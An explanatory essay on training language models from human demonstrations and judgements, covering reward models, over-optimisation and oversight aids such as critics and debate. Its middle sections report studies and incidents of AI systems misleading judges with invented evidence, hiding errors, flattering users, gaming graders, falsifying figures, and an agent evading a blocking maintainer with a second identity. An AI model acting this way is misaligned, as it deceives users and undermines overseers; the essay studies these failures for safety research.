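To train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI paid 40 contractors who had passed a screening test to write good demonstrations (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The contractors answered about 13,000 prompts, some from users of OpenAI's models and the rest written by the contractors themselves. They also ranked the models' answers to about 33,000 prompts. Judges preferred the answers of the final model, which was also trained on the rankings, to those of the model trained only on demonstrations 73.4% of the time.

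The contractors' demonstrations were valuable too. They prepared GPT-3, the starting model, for users' requests better than large public collections of language tasks with known answers did. When Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on two such collections, the resulting models won only 26.8% and 29.8% of their comparisons with the model trained on the demonstrations.

People can write both summaries and answers themselves, so neither study tests the case where judgements are necessary because nobody can demonstrate the task. The two kinds of training also did not receive equal human effort. Judgements improved models that had already learned from the available demonstrations, but another 33,000 well-written answers might also have improved InstructGPT. Because judges decided which model did better, a model could score higher by learning what judges like, even where that differs from what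 helps the user.

### What a reward model adds

These models benefited from new human data, but they also learned from it less directly, through a reward model. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) investigated why this extra step helps. Their experiments compare two ways of using the same judgements, rather than judgements with demonstrations, but they suggest where some of RLHF's advantage comes from.

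It is puzzling that the extra step helps at all. Let $w$ be what people want, $D$ their recorded judgements, $\hat r$ the reward model and $\hat\pi$ the policy trained on it. If the reward model learns about $w$ only from $D$, and the policy learns only from the reward model, then a basic result of information theory, the data processing inequality, gives

$$I(w;\hat\pi) \le I(w;\hat r) \le I(w;D)$$

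where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. Each step can lose information about what people want but can't add any. The policy writes new answers during training, but the reward model scores them, so they contain no new human judgements.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the separate reward model and adjusts the policy until its own probabilities account for the judgements. Swamy and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions both routes lead to the same policy. In the simplest version of the theorem,

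$$\hat\pi_{\text{direct}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\pi}\left[\hat r(\xi)\right] + H(\pi)$$

where $\xi$ is an answer and $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy, a bonus for giving varied answers. The left side is the policy fitted directly to the judgements, and the right side is the policy that reinforcement learning finds for the fitted reward model. The theorem assumes that both training steps find the exact best solution and that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions.

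Suppose there are only two possible answers and people prefer A to B 73% of the time. A reward model fits this by scoring A 1 point higher than B. The policy that maximises reward plus entropy then makes A $e^1 \approx 2.7$ times as likely as B, so it gives answer A 73% of the time. Direct training reaches the same policy without a reward model, by adjusting the probabilities of the two answers until their ratio matches the judgements, which is also 2.7 to 1.

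In practice the detour helps. Swamy and colleagues trained models on the Reddit judgements from Stiennon and colleagues' study. One version used DPO on the recorded pairs. For the other, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the top and bottom ones. The second version did better according to GPT-4o, by 10 to 12 percentage points across different amounts of data, even though both used the same human judgements, starting model and optimiser. The researchers then tested several explanations:

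| Proposed explanation | Evidence against it as the full explanation |
|---|---|
| The policy's own text is more useful to learn from | The reward model that labels this text learned from the same old judgements |
| The reward model's version stays closer to the starting model | Both versions used the same penalty for moving away |
| More examples make the search for a good policy easier | Almost three times as many examples barely helped |
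| A reward model can make use of more varied text | A further round of training still helped when all the judged text came from one model |
| A reward model copes better with unfamiliar text | It was also more accurate on familiar text, which still needed explaining |

They found the most support for an explanation based on the generation-verification gap. In a maze, for example, a learner can recognise a successful route by knowing only that it should reach the exit without passing through a wall. It can learn this rule by comparing a few good routes with bad ones. To produce a route directly, it must know which way to turn at every junction, and the comparisons may not cover them all. If it learns the simple rule first, it can work out the turns by practising in the maze, without asking anyone else.

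In symbols, let $\Pi$ be the set of all policies the network could represent, and $\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}}$ the simple reward functions. Direct training searches all of $\Pi$. Training through a simple reward model searches only the policies that are best for some simple reward,

$$\Pi(\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}}) \subset \Pi$$

and a smaller set needs less data to search. This doesn't contradict the information argument. The judgements contain the same information either way, but a preference for simple rules helps the learner use it.

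If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as complicated as producing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they asked for two-word summaries, which require almost no planning, and the advantage fell to about one percentage point. Second, they replaced the judge with a formula that measures overlap with a particular human summary. A reward model would need the information in that summary to predict the score, and a policy with the same information could simply write the summary out. In this test, the extra step gave no improvement.

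A reward model much smaller than the policy also worked almost as well as one of the same size, which suggests that recognising a good summary is simpler than writing one. But two-word summaries may leave little room for improvement under any method, and all these experiments involve summarisation. Swamy and colleagues present their explanation as one they tried and failed to refute.

If Swamy and colleagues are right, some of what RLHF gains over supervised fine-tuning comes from learning to recognise good work before learning to produce it. Demonstrations can provide this benefit too. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations before training a policy, and Swamy and colleagues cite studies in which this kind of training beat ordinary fine-tuning on the same demonstrations. InstructGPT's 73.4% therefore combines the effect of training on judgements with the effect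 of learning a reward first.

### When demonstrations leave little to add

*Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Sagtani and Garg, 2026) separated the contribution of each stage of training, using a program instead of a person as the grader. The task was to diagnose faults in the training of AI models. The model received a broken configuration and log extracts, and had to name the fault, calculate certain quantities and correct the settings. The program gave partial credit for each part. It had also generated the problems, so it could supply a perfect answer for each.

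In a pilot, a 3-billion-parameter model initially scored 0.311 out of 1 on the harder test problems. It scored 0.785 after one pass through 1,200 demonstrations, but 0.314 after 15 steps of reinforcement learning without demonstrations. The researchers then changed their question to what reinforcement learning adds after demonstrations, and decided how they would analyse the results before running the full experiment.

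| Training | Harder problems | Problems with unfamiliar wording or settings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.340 |
| 60 steps of reinforcement learning | 0.325 | 0.370 |
| Demonstrations | 0.828 | 0.855 |
| Demonstrations, then 60 steps of reinforcement learning | 0.830 | 0.858 |

On the kinds of problem where Sagtani and Garg expected a gain, reinforcement learning after demonstrations added 0.22 points on a 100-point scale, which could easily be due to chance. On the unfamiliar problems it added 0.33 points, which is still tiny but less likely to be due to chance.

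They suspect that reinforcement learning didn't help more because the model's remaining mistakes were too consistent. Their algorithm, GRPO, learns nothing from a problem if the model misses the same part of it in every attempt. After training on demonstrations, the model got the same score in all three attempts at 95 of the 160 harder problems that it had not fully solved.

The experiment favoured demonstrations, which were perfect and plentiful and covered the same kinds of problem as the test. It also used one small model, one training run and only 60 steps of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, by contrast, improved greatly without worked solutions, but it was a far larger model and could already solve some of its problems. Sagtani and Garg's result shows why a developer who trains on demonstrations and then on rewards shouldn't credit the second stage with the whole improvement,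 but it doesn't set a limit on reinforcement learning in general.

### Why practice combines them

Demonstrations are most useful at the start, when the policy rarely does anything right. Suppose it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and a judge compares 750 pairs an hour. She sees 1,500 attempts an hour, so she waits nearly seven hours on average for the first success. If copying a few demonstrations raises the success rate to one in 20, she sees 75 successes an hour, and her judgements can start to separate good attempts from better ones. On tasks where partial progress is visible, such as the backflip, a judge can reward that progress and may not need demonstrations.

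A mathematical argument also supports this order. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* proves that, under a standard model of human choice, collecting demonstrations before asking for comparisons yields at least as much information about the reward function as the reverse. A demonstration provides the same information whenever it comes, but a robot that has already seen one can ask better questions. If the owner of the table-clearing robot carries the glasses out first, the robot can find out why by asking her to compare a clip in which it fetches distant glasses first with one in which it starts with the nearest plates. Without the demonstration, it might have used that question to find out whether she minds it hitting the lamp.

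The same study considers which questions people can answer. Asking a passenger whether a car should merge into traffic at 24.9 or 25.1 miles an hour provides no useful information, because the passenger can't tell the difference. The study's algorithm chooses pairs where it can't predict the person's answer but the person is likely to find the choice easy. It stops asking when the expected information is no longer worth the person's time.

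Judgements help most once the machine can produce a range of reasonable attempts and the demonstrations are holding it back. The demonstrators may have been careless, as on Reddit, had trouble with the controls, as with the robot arm, or not been very good at the task, as in Enduro. Continuing to copy them can make the system worse. When Ibarz and colleagues gradually removed the pressure to copy the tester, performance improved in Enduro but fell in Montezuma's Revenge, where the tester was excellent.

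A chatbot's training follows much the same order. Pretraining on human text and fine-tuning on written answers make the model good enough that its attempts are worth comparing, and judgements then train it to produce more like the better ones. If nobody can perform the task, the first stage needs other training data, such as demonstrations of related tasks or of the parts that people can do. If none of the resulting attempts looks better than the rest, the judge has no reason to prefer any of them, as with the thousands of clips from Montezuma's Revenge.

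## What happens when a system is trained to win approval

When a judge can tell a system's attempts apart, training makes the ones she rates highly more common. These include attempts she overrates, so a judge who is accurate enough to grade ordinary work may not be accurate enough to train a system. Supporters of training on demonstrations point out that a system that only copies people has no rating to raise.

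### Picking the best of a hundred attempts

Suppose the quality $Q$ of a machine's attempts follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The judge's verdict on an attempt is

$$V = Q + E$$

where her error $E$ is independent of quality and has the same spread. This judge picks the better of two random attempts 75% of the time.

The best of 100 attempts is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean in quality, and a perfect judge would pick it. Our judge picks the attempt she rates highest. Her verdicts vary $\sqrt{2}$ times as much as quality does, so the highest of 100 averages about 3.5 on the same scale. Half of that is quality and half is error, so the real gain is about 1.8. She overestimates the gain by a factor of two, but she still chooses well, and with more attempts her choice would be better on average.

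A second judge assesses the quality of 99 in 100 attempts exactly. The other 1 in 100 happens to contain something that makes her overrate it by a large amount unrelated to its quality. She picks the better of two random attempts about 99% of the time. But when she picks the best of 100 attempts, the chance that she overrates at least one is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%, and she then picks an attempt that is only average.

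| Number of attempts | Gain with a perfect judge | Gain with the 75% judge | Gain with the 99% judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

The second judge's gain peaks at about 1.5 with 20 to 25 attempts, then disappears as the number of attempts grows. Her errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme ones are much more common than under a bell curve. She is by far the better judge for grading a single piece of work, but the first judge is better for training, which searches through a great many attempts.

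### Measured over-optimisation

To measure over-optimisation, researchers need to know the true quality of every answer. They usually use a large reward model in place of people and treat its scores as the truth. They train a smaller reward model on the large one's comparisons, then select answers or train a policy to score highly on the small one. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, recount the best-known result, by Leo Gao and colleagues in 2023. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the true score at first rose with the square root of the KL divergence between the two, then declined. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), DPO shows a similar decline, even though it has no separate reward model.

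Selecting the best answers would make quality rise with about the square root of the divergence from the starting model. Picking the best of $n$ answers gives a divergence of $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is 3.6 for 100 answers. If quality follows a bell curve, a policy with divergence $K$ can gain at most $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations. For 100 answers this limit is 2.7, close to the 2.5 that a perfect judge achieves.

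Aouad and colleagues added the amount of human data to this formula. With $M$ comparisons, the limit becomes

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The new term appears because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and in this model the data contain no information about the rest. Even if every answer were relevant to every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the limit only from 3.8 standard deviations to 5.2.

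They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter judge and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each reward model, they selected the best of up to 8,192 answers and recorded the highest true score along the way. This peak grew roughly with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, as predicted, though for the smallest reward model $\ln M$ fitted about equally well. They advise letting the permitted divergence grow only as fast as the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They did not train a policy or use human judges, and their theory assumes that quality follows a bell curve.

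In these experiments the large judge is right by definition, so the curves measure only how far the reward model differs from the judge. But a human judge is sometimes wrong, and collecting more comparisons brings the reward model closer to all of her verdicts, including the mistaken ones.

### Judges with three to ten minutes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how training affects the judges' accuracy. They used two tasks whose answers were known but hard to check quickly. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its choice. The judge could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, the model wrote a program. The judge could run it on test cases and had ten minutes to decide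 whether it was correct. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers, and ten students with Python experience judged the programs. The judges earned more money for correct verdicts.

The models had about 7 billion parameters and learned from demonstrations first. Wen and colleagues then trained them with three different rewards. Two were reward models for the questions, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on a large public collection of chatbot comparisons. There were too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, judges had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and this reward matched the judges' verdicts almost as well as the judges matched one another.

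| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Mistaken verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, chatbot comparisons | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The last column covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so it shows that the errors had become more convincing. With the first reward, the judges ended up less accurate than chance. Those who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so the judges hadn't stopped trying.

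Wen and colleagues read the outputs to see how training had changed them. Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the trained version's invented statistics and quotations were more plausible. It also defended one answer throughout, whereas the earlier version sometimes switched answers partway through. Programs written by the trained coding model could pass every test a judge wrote while failing most of the full test suite. They were also harder to read, which left the judges more dependent on their tests.

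As a control, the researchers trained the models on true correctness and repeated the human evaluation on 160 of the 250 problems. Correctness improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the judges' acceptance of wrong answers rose far less than it had with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the models learned to mislead because of those rewards, not because of reinforcement learning itself.

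### A failed replication

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an ICLR blog post by Aaryan Chandna and Lukas Fluri, argues that flaws in the training explain much of this result. The training code cut the passages to about a tenth of their average length. Using GPT-4o, Chandna and Fluri estimated that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passages at all, so they could not reward answers for being correct, but they could still reward arguments that sounded right.

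Chandna and Fluri reran the version with chatbot comparisons, though without human judges. They used a newer model, had it reason before answering, and gave both the model and the reward model the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original study it had stayed near 50%. When they removed the passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from the passages. Even without the passages, accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, whereas it had fallen in their copy of the original setup.

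*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team. They argue that training software commonly cuts off long texts, and that hiding the passage from the reward model represents people who have no time to check it. The code also cut off roughly a third of the programming problems, but Chandna and Fluri would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on programs, so the programming result is the stronger evidence.

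The human verdicts still show that a model can learn to make its errors more convincing. The dispute is about how often ordinary RLHF causes this. In the rerun, the model had enough information to find the right answer and the reward model had enough to check it, so accuracy was a good way to earn reward. In the original study, neither model had enough information. Neither study tested a case where the model can find the right answer but the judge can't check it, which might happen on tasks that no person can perform.

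### When the judge sees only part of what happened

A judge can also make the same mistake every time because her evidence is incomplete. Lang and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. Suppose a machine installs software, and the judge sees only its message log. She gives 10 points to a log with no unresolved errors and 0 to any other. The installation works on the first attempt 70% of the time. If it fails, the machine can report the error, try to fix it (which works two times out of three), or suppress the error message.

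| What the machine does about errors | Average points | Installations that work |
|---|---|---|
| Reports them | 7 | 70% |
| Tries to fix them | 9 | 90% |
| Hides them | 10 | 70% |

Training on these points teaches the machine to hide errors. The judge reads every log correctly, and hiring more judges wouldn't help, because they would all see the same log. Lowering the score for every clean log (one with no unresolved errors) wouldn't help either. If a clean log earned 7 points instead of 10, hiding errors would earn 7 on average, while fixing them would earn 6.3.

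OpenAI's announcement of its 2017 work on human judgements describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects. It learned to hold its hand in front of the object, which from the camera's angle looked like a successful grasp. Lang and colleagues describe a case in which a language model gives the user a desirable answer and secretly changes a file to make the answer look true. The user rewards the answer, so training reinforces the tampering.

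### Flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The update had done well in standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

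Because OpenAI changed several things at once, we can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings. But the incident involved real users of a widely used product, whereas Wen and colleagues studied small models in a laboratory. Chandna and Fluri accept that training on users' ratings has produced misleading systems in practice, but they think this reveals little about training on the verdicts of hired judges. A hired judge usually follows written instructions and has no personal stake in the answer, while a user may be rating a reply about her own business plan.

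If a person likes being flattered about her plan, her thumbs-up is a mistake only if she wanted to know whether the plan would work, and the rating doesn't show whether she did. Asking her again a month later, once she knows how the plan turned out, would be more informative, but few training methods allow for such a long delay.

### Learning what the grader wants

In each of these cases, training reinforces specific behaviours that earn approval. A capable model might learn the more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves just like one that has learned to pursue the task itself.

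Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two apart by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. According to these, the grader prefers one kind of behaviour, $f$, while users or developers prefer the opposite. A second copy trained on documents with the preferences reversed. The researchers then compared how often each copy did $f$:

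$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $R$ is the rate of $f$, $G$ is the grader and $D$ is the other party. A positive difference means the model sides with the grader. The two parties had to be in conflict because, when the documents described only one party's wishes, models tended to assume that the other parties wanted the same thing. As a check, the researchers applied the method to three models they had trained to please a particular party, and it correctly identified that party in most tests.

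They then applied it to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Some documents concerned trivial matters, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided with the grader more at later stages. Its behavior changed much less when the conflict was between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. The trend toward the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

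Another test made honesty conflict with finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete the task only by using that tool.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

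If the late version had believed that the grader wanted honesty, it would have looked more honest than the early one. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify figures in a report, showed the same pattern. Højmark and colleagues checked whether later versions learned the documents' content better or reasoned for longer, and found that neither adequately explained the trend. They couldn't rule out that some difference between the documents favoured one party. The versions they tested also had no safety training, so the results don't show how the released o3 would behave.

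Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, drew a much broader conclusion in lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to Field, the underlying concern is that training rewards systems for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano also said systems can detect when someone is testing them and already adjust to what the evaluator seems to want.

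His example came from a safety evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. An agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. When a human maintainer blocked it, the agent created a second identity, which posed as a user of the software and argued that the request was reasonable. This incident and the o3 results support the claim that systems game their grading. The forecast also assumes that systems will soon be powerful enough to take control and that systems that game tests will go on to do so. Neither the o3 study nor this incident tested those assumptions.

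### Which of these failures a program would share

The grader in Højmark and colleagues' documents graded code automatically, so replacing people with programs would not prevent a model from learning to please its grader. Wen and colleagues' programming experiment also computed the reward with a program during training. Human judges only evaluated the results, but the trained model still became better at misleading them.

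Programs had the same problem long before language models. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that learned to play a boat-racing game from the game's score. It steered the boat in circles, hitting the same targets, instead of finishing the race. Højmark and colleagues recount a recent case in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's secret tests.

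| Failure | Rewards from human judgements | Rewards computed by a program |
|---|---|---|
| The reward rises while quality falls | Yes | Yes, if the checks are incomplete |
| The machine hides what it did wrong | Yes | Yes, if the program sees only part of the result |
| The model learns to do whatever the grader rewards | Probably | Yes, in the o3 experiments |
| The reward model misjudges unfamiliar answers | Yes | No, because there is no reward model |
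| Flattery or a confident tone earns approval | Yes | No, unless an AI model does the scoring |

A proof checker avoids most of these problems if the theorem is stated correctly and the checker has no bugs. For most other tasks, adding tests can usually make a program's checks more thorough, which is easier than making a person harder to flatter.

### Ways to reduce the damage

Christiano and colleagues found that judging new attempts throughout training can stop the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. This works only if the judge is right. The judge of the software installations would keep approving the clean logs. And if a model has learned to follow its grader's wishes, new judgements may only update its estimate of those wishes.

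Limiting how far the policy moves from its starting point helps even when the judge is wrong. The 99% judge does best with 20 to 25 attempts, which corresponds to a divergence of a little over 2. But nobody knows the best number in advance, because finding it requires knowing the true quality. A limit also rules out good work that the starting model would almost never produce, such as Move 37. Developers can also train several reward models and trust only the scores on which they agree. Aouad and colleagues list this among methods that reduce over-optimisation, but reward models trained on the same judge's decisions can share her mistakes.

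Giving the judge better information addresses the cause more directly. If she could test the installed software, hiding errors would earn 7 points and fixing them 9, so training would teach the machine to fix them. Christiano thinks better graders will help for the next few generations of models, according to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). Christiano doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, under human control.

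Information also helps only if the judge has time to use it. The readers in Wen and colleagues' study had the whole passage, but few people could check a well-made argument against 5,000 tokens of text in three minutes.

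## Whether people can be helped to judge what they cannot do

A judge with only three minutes could check an argument against a single paragraph if an assistant showed her which paragraph mattered. Supporters of training on judgements want AI systems to give this kind of help. They accept that unaided judgement fails when tasks are hard enough, but hope that help from AI will let people judge harder tasks as the systems improve.

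### Building up from easier tasks

Leike and colleagues call their version of this idea recursive reward modelling. It is for results that people can't judge directly, perhaps because they are very technical, like machine code, or because their effects are slow to appear, like those of a new gene in an ecosystem. The method repeats ordinary training on judgements, and each round supplies assistants for the next:

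1. Train a system on a task that a person can judge alone.
2. Let this system help her judge a harder task, for instance by summarising material or solving part of the problem.
3. Train a new system on the judgements she makes with this help.
4. Let the new system help her judge a task that is harder still, and repeat.

The reasoning again depends on judging being easier than producing. Summarising the plot of a fantasy novel or checking its spelling is easier than writing the novel, so a system that can't yet write one may already be able to help someone judge one.

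Suppose a city wants a model to write a 300-page report on whether to replace its water pipes, and the engineer who has to judge the report has one day. She first trains three assistants on jobs she can check in minutes. The first finds the passage in a cited study that supports a given claim, the second redoes a calculation and shows each step, and the third lists the assumptions in a chapter. The main model then writes two versions of the report. The assistants check 400 claims and 60 calculations in each and bring her the dozen that look wrong. She examines those herself and picks the better report, and her choice trains the main model. Later, that model could help her judge a building plan for the whole city.

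This works only if the assistants' mistakes don't compound. Suppose each assistant is right 95% of the time, and a judgement is right only if three assistants, working on different parts, are all right. If their mistakes are independent, the judgement is right $0.95^3 \approx 86\%$ of the time. If the next system is only as reliable as the judgements it learned from, and she relies on three copies of it in the same way, the figure falls to 63%, and a round later to 25%. But if three assistants check the same point and she goes with the majority, she is right

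$$3(0.95)^2 - 2(0.95)^3 \approx 99.3\%$$

of the time, and mistakes become rarer with each round. This calculation also assumes independent mistakes, and copies of one model are likely to make the same ones. Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors accumulate. They suggest using groups of assistants, or training some of them to look for mistakes.

The parts of the evaluation must also cover everything that matters. Every claim and calculation in the report may be correct even though the report leaves out a cheaper way to repair the pipes. If no assistant looks for omissions, training does not reward the model for including the cheaper option. Leike and colleagues warn that a system may do anything with an aspect that the evaluation neglects. They propose that one assistant suggest how to divide the evaluation and another look for what the division leaves out. If both overlook the same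 thing, the engineer has to notice it herself.

### Summarising whole books

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tried this approach on novels. Their model, a version of GPT-3, summarised short sections of a book, then summarised batches of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. People trained it by writing summaries and comparing its attempts. They judged each summary only against the text it summarised, which was either a section of the book or a batch of earlier summaries, so they could judge a summary of the whole book without reading the book. Having people read whole books would have made each piece of training data more than 50 times as expensive.

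To test the model, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's out of 7. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones. But more than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5, and human summaries sometimes received the same scores.

Summaries of whole books scored well below summaries of individual parts, because errors compounded from one level to the next. Training on the higher levels didn't solve this. A model trained only on the opening part of each book did about as well as one trained on every level.

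Summaries that seemed right for each section didn't always produce a good summary of the whole book, either. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand, meaning for a dance. The model saw only that section and wrote that he had proposed marriage. A judge who saw only the same section could not have corrected this. Wu and colleagues also describe resentment that builds up through details too minor for a chapter summary. The final summary could then miss a major theme even if every chapter summary was good.

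The project also compared demonstrations with judgements more fairly than most studies, because the same people supplied both and the researchers timed both. On short sections, a smaller model did about as well with 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons as with 10,000 demonstrations. With 10,000 of each, it clearly beat a model trained on 20,000 demonstrations, even though a comparison took a third as long as a demonstration.

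### Critics that point out flaws

A flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out, so an assistant can also help people judge a result by criticising it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a model to imitate human criticisms of summaries. Judges listed every flaw they could find in a summary, and some judges were given eight criticisms from the model to help them. The judges with this help found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. They also gave the model's own summaries an average of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6 from judges without help.

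The extra flaws might have been false alarms that judges accepted because the model suggested them. To check, the researchers had people write misleading summaries and record the flaw they had planted. Judges found the planted flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% with it. The people who planted the flaws considered 73% of the criticisms made without help valid, and 71% of those made with it. The suggestions therefore didn't make the judges much less careful, but even with help they missed more than half of the planted flaws.

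The model may have been able to detect some of what they missed. Saunders and colleagues compared how well models could tell that a summary was flawed with how well they could explain what was wrong. Even large models seemed to detect flaws they didn't describe, and the researchers found no clear sign that this gap narrowed as models grew.

OpenAI then trained a critic for code, called CriticGPT, on human judgements of its criticisms. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. CriticGPT caught far more of these bugs than other contractors, who typically had five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code.

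Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete reviews than those who worked alone. Their reviews also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints, though fewer than CriticGPT's own. A longer list of complaints tends to include more real bugs and more imaginary ones, and McAleese and colleagues didn't know which balance of the two would produce the best training data.

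They also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a person had rated as flawless. Where it flagged a problem, reviewers who saw its comment agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a much lower rating. In a separate check without comments, second reviewers gave such low ratings only 6% of the time. The difference doesn't measure how much the comments helped reviewers, because the first group contained only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. But CriticGPT did find real mistakes that the original judges had missed, mostly in tasks unrelated to code.

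### Advice from a system that is sometimes wrong

A programmer can check whether a bug is real by running the code, but someone with no legal training has a harder time checking what an assistant tells her about contract law. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to a chatbot. The chatbot's answers were right 75% of the time, so participants would have done better by copying them.

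Half the participants first read arguments for both answers. This made no significant difference to their overall accuracy, but they did better on questions that the chatbot got wrong.

In a second experiment, 106 freelancers spent about 20 minutes per question researching online whether a model's answer was right. Half also received a list of points to investigate, written by the same model. The freelancers were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it, while the model was right 75% of the time. The research made both groups more confident in the model's answers, even when those answers were wrong.

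An earlier study found that people working with a chatbot outperformed either working alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data, they found signs that people had answered the factual questions themselves when they knew the answer and trusted the chatbot when they didn't. This strategy works only while people know things that the model doesn't, which will become less common as models improve.

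For training, however, a judge who is right 71% of the time can be more useful than one who is right 75% of the time. A person who always agrees with the chatbot is right 75% of the time here, but her verdicts are useless for training because she approves wrong answers as often as right ones. The results of the first experiment imply that participants accepted about 82% of the chatbot's right answers and 62% of its wrong ones. The 20-point difference is a usable but weak signal. Not all of it came from the participants' own judgement, because in 20 of the 72 cases where they reached the right answer despite a wrong original answer from the chatbot, the chatbot had itself argued for the right answer during the conversation.

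### Debate

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two copies of a model argue for different answers and a person decides which is right. Without help, the judge only needs to find an answer $x$ to question $q$ that she accepts. In a debate, she should still accept it after hearing any objection $y$:

$$\exists x\,\forall y.\; H(q, x, y)$$

The judge can't consider every objection, but training the opponent to win pushes it to raise the one most likely to change her mind. Debate assumes that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

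In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people were 10% more accurate overall at judging claims about COVID-19 with a debate than with a single AI adviser. Sceptics needed more help but improved less (4.7%) than people with mainstream beliefs (15.2%).

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on scientific and technical topics that most people know little about. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers also tested a single adviser that argued for an assigned answer, and had AI models judge the debates. The table shows how often judges chose the correct answer out of two.

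| Judge | Help | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| One person | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Group vote, weighted by confidence | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small open model | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

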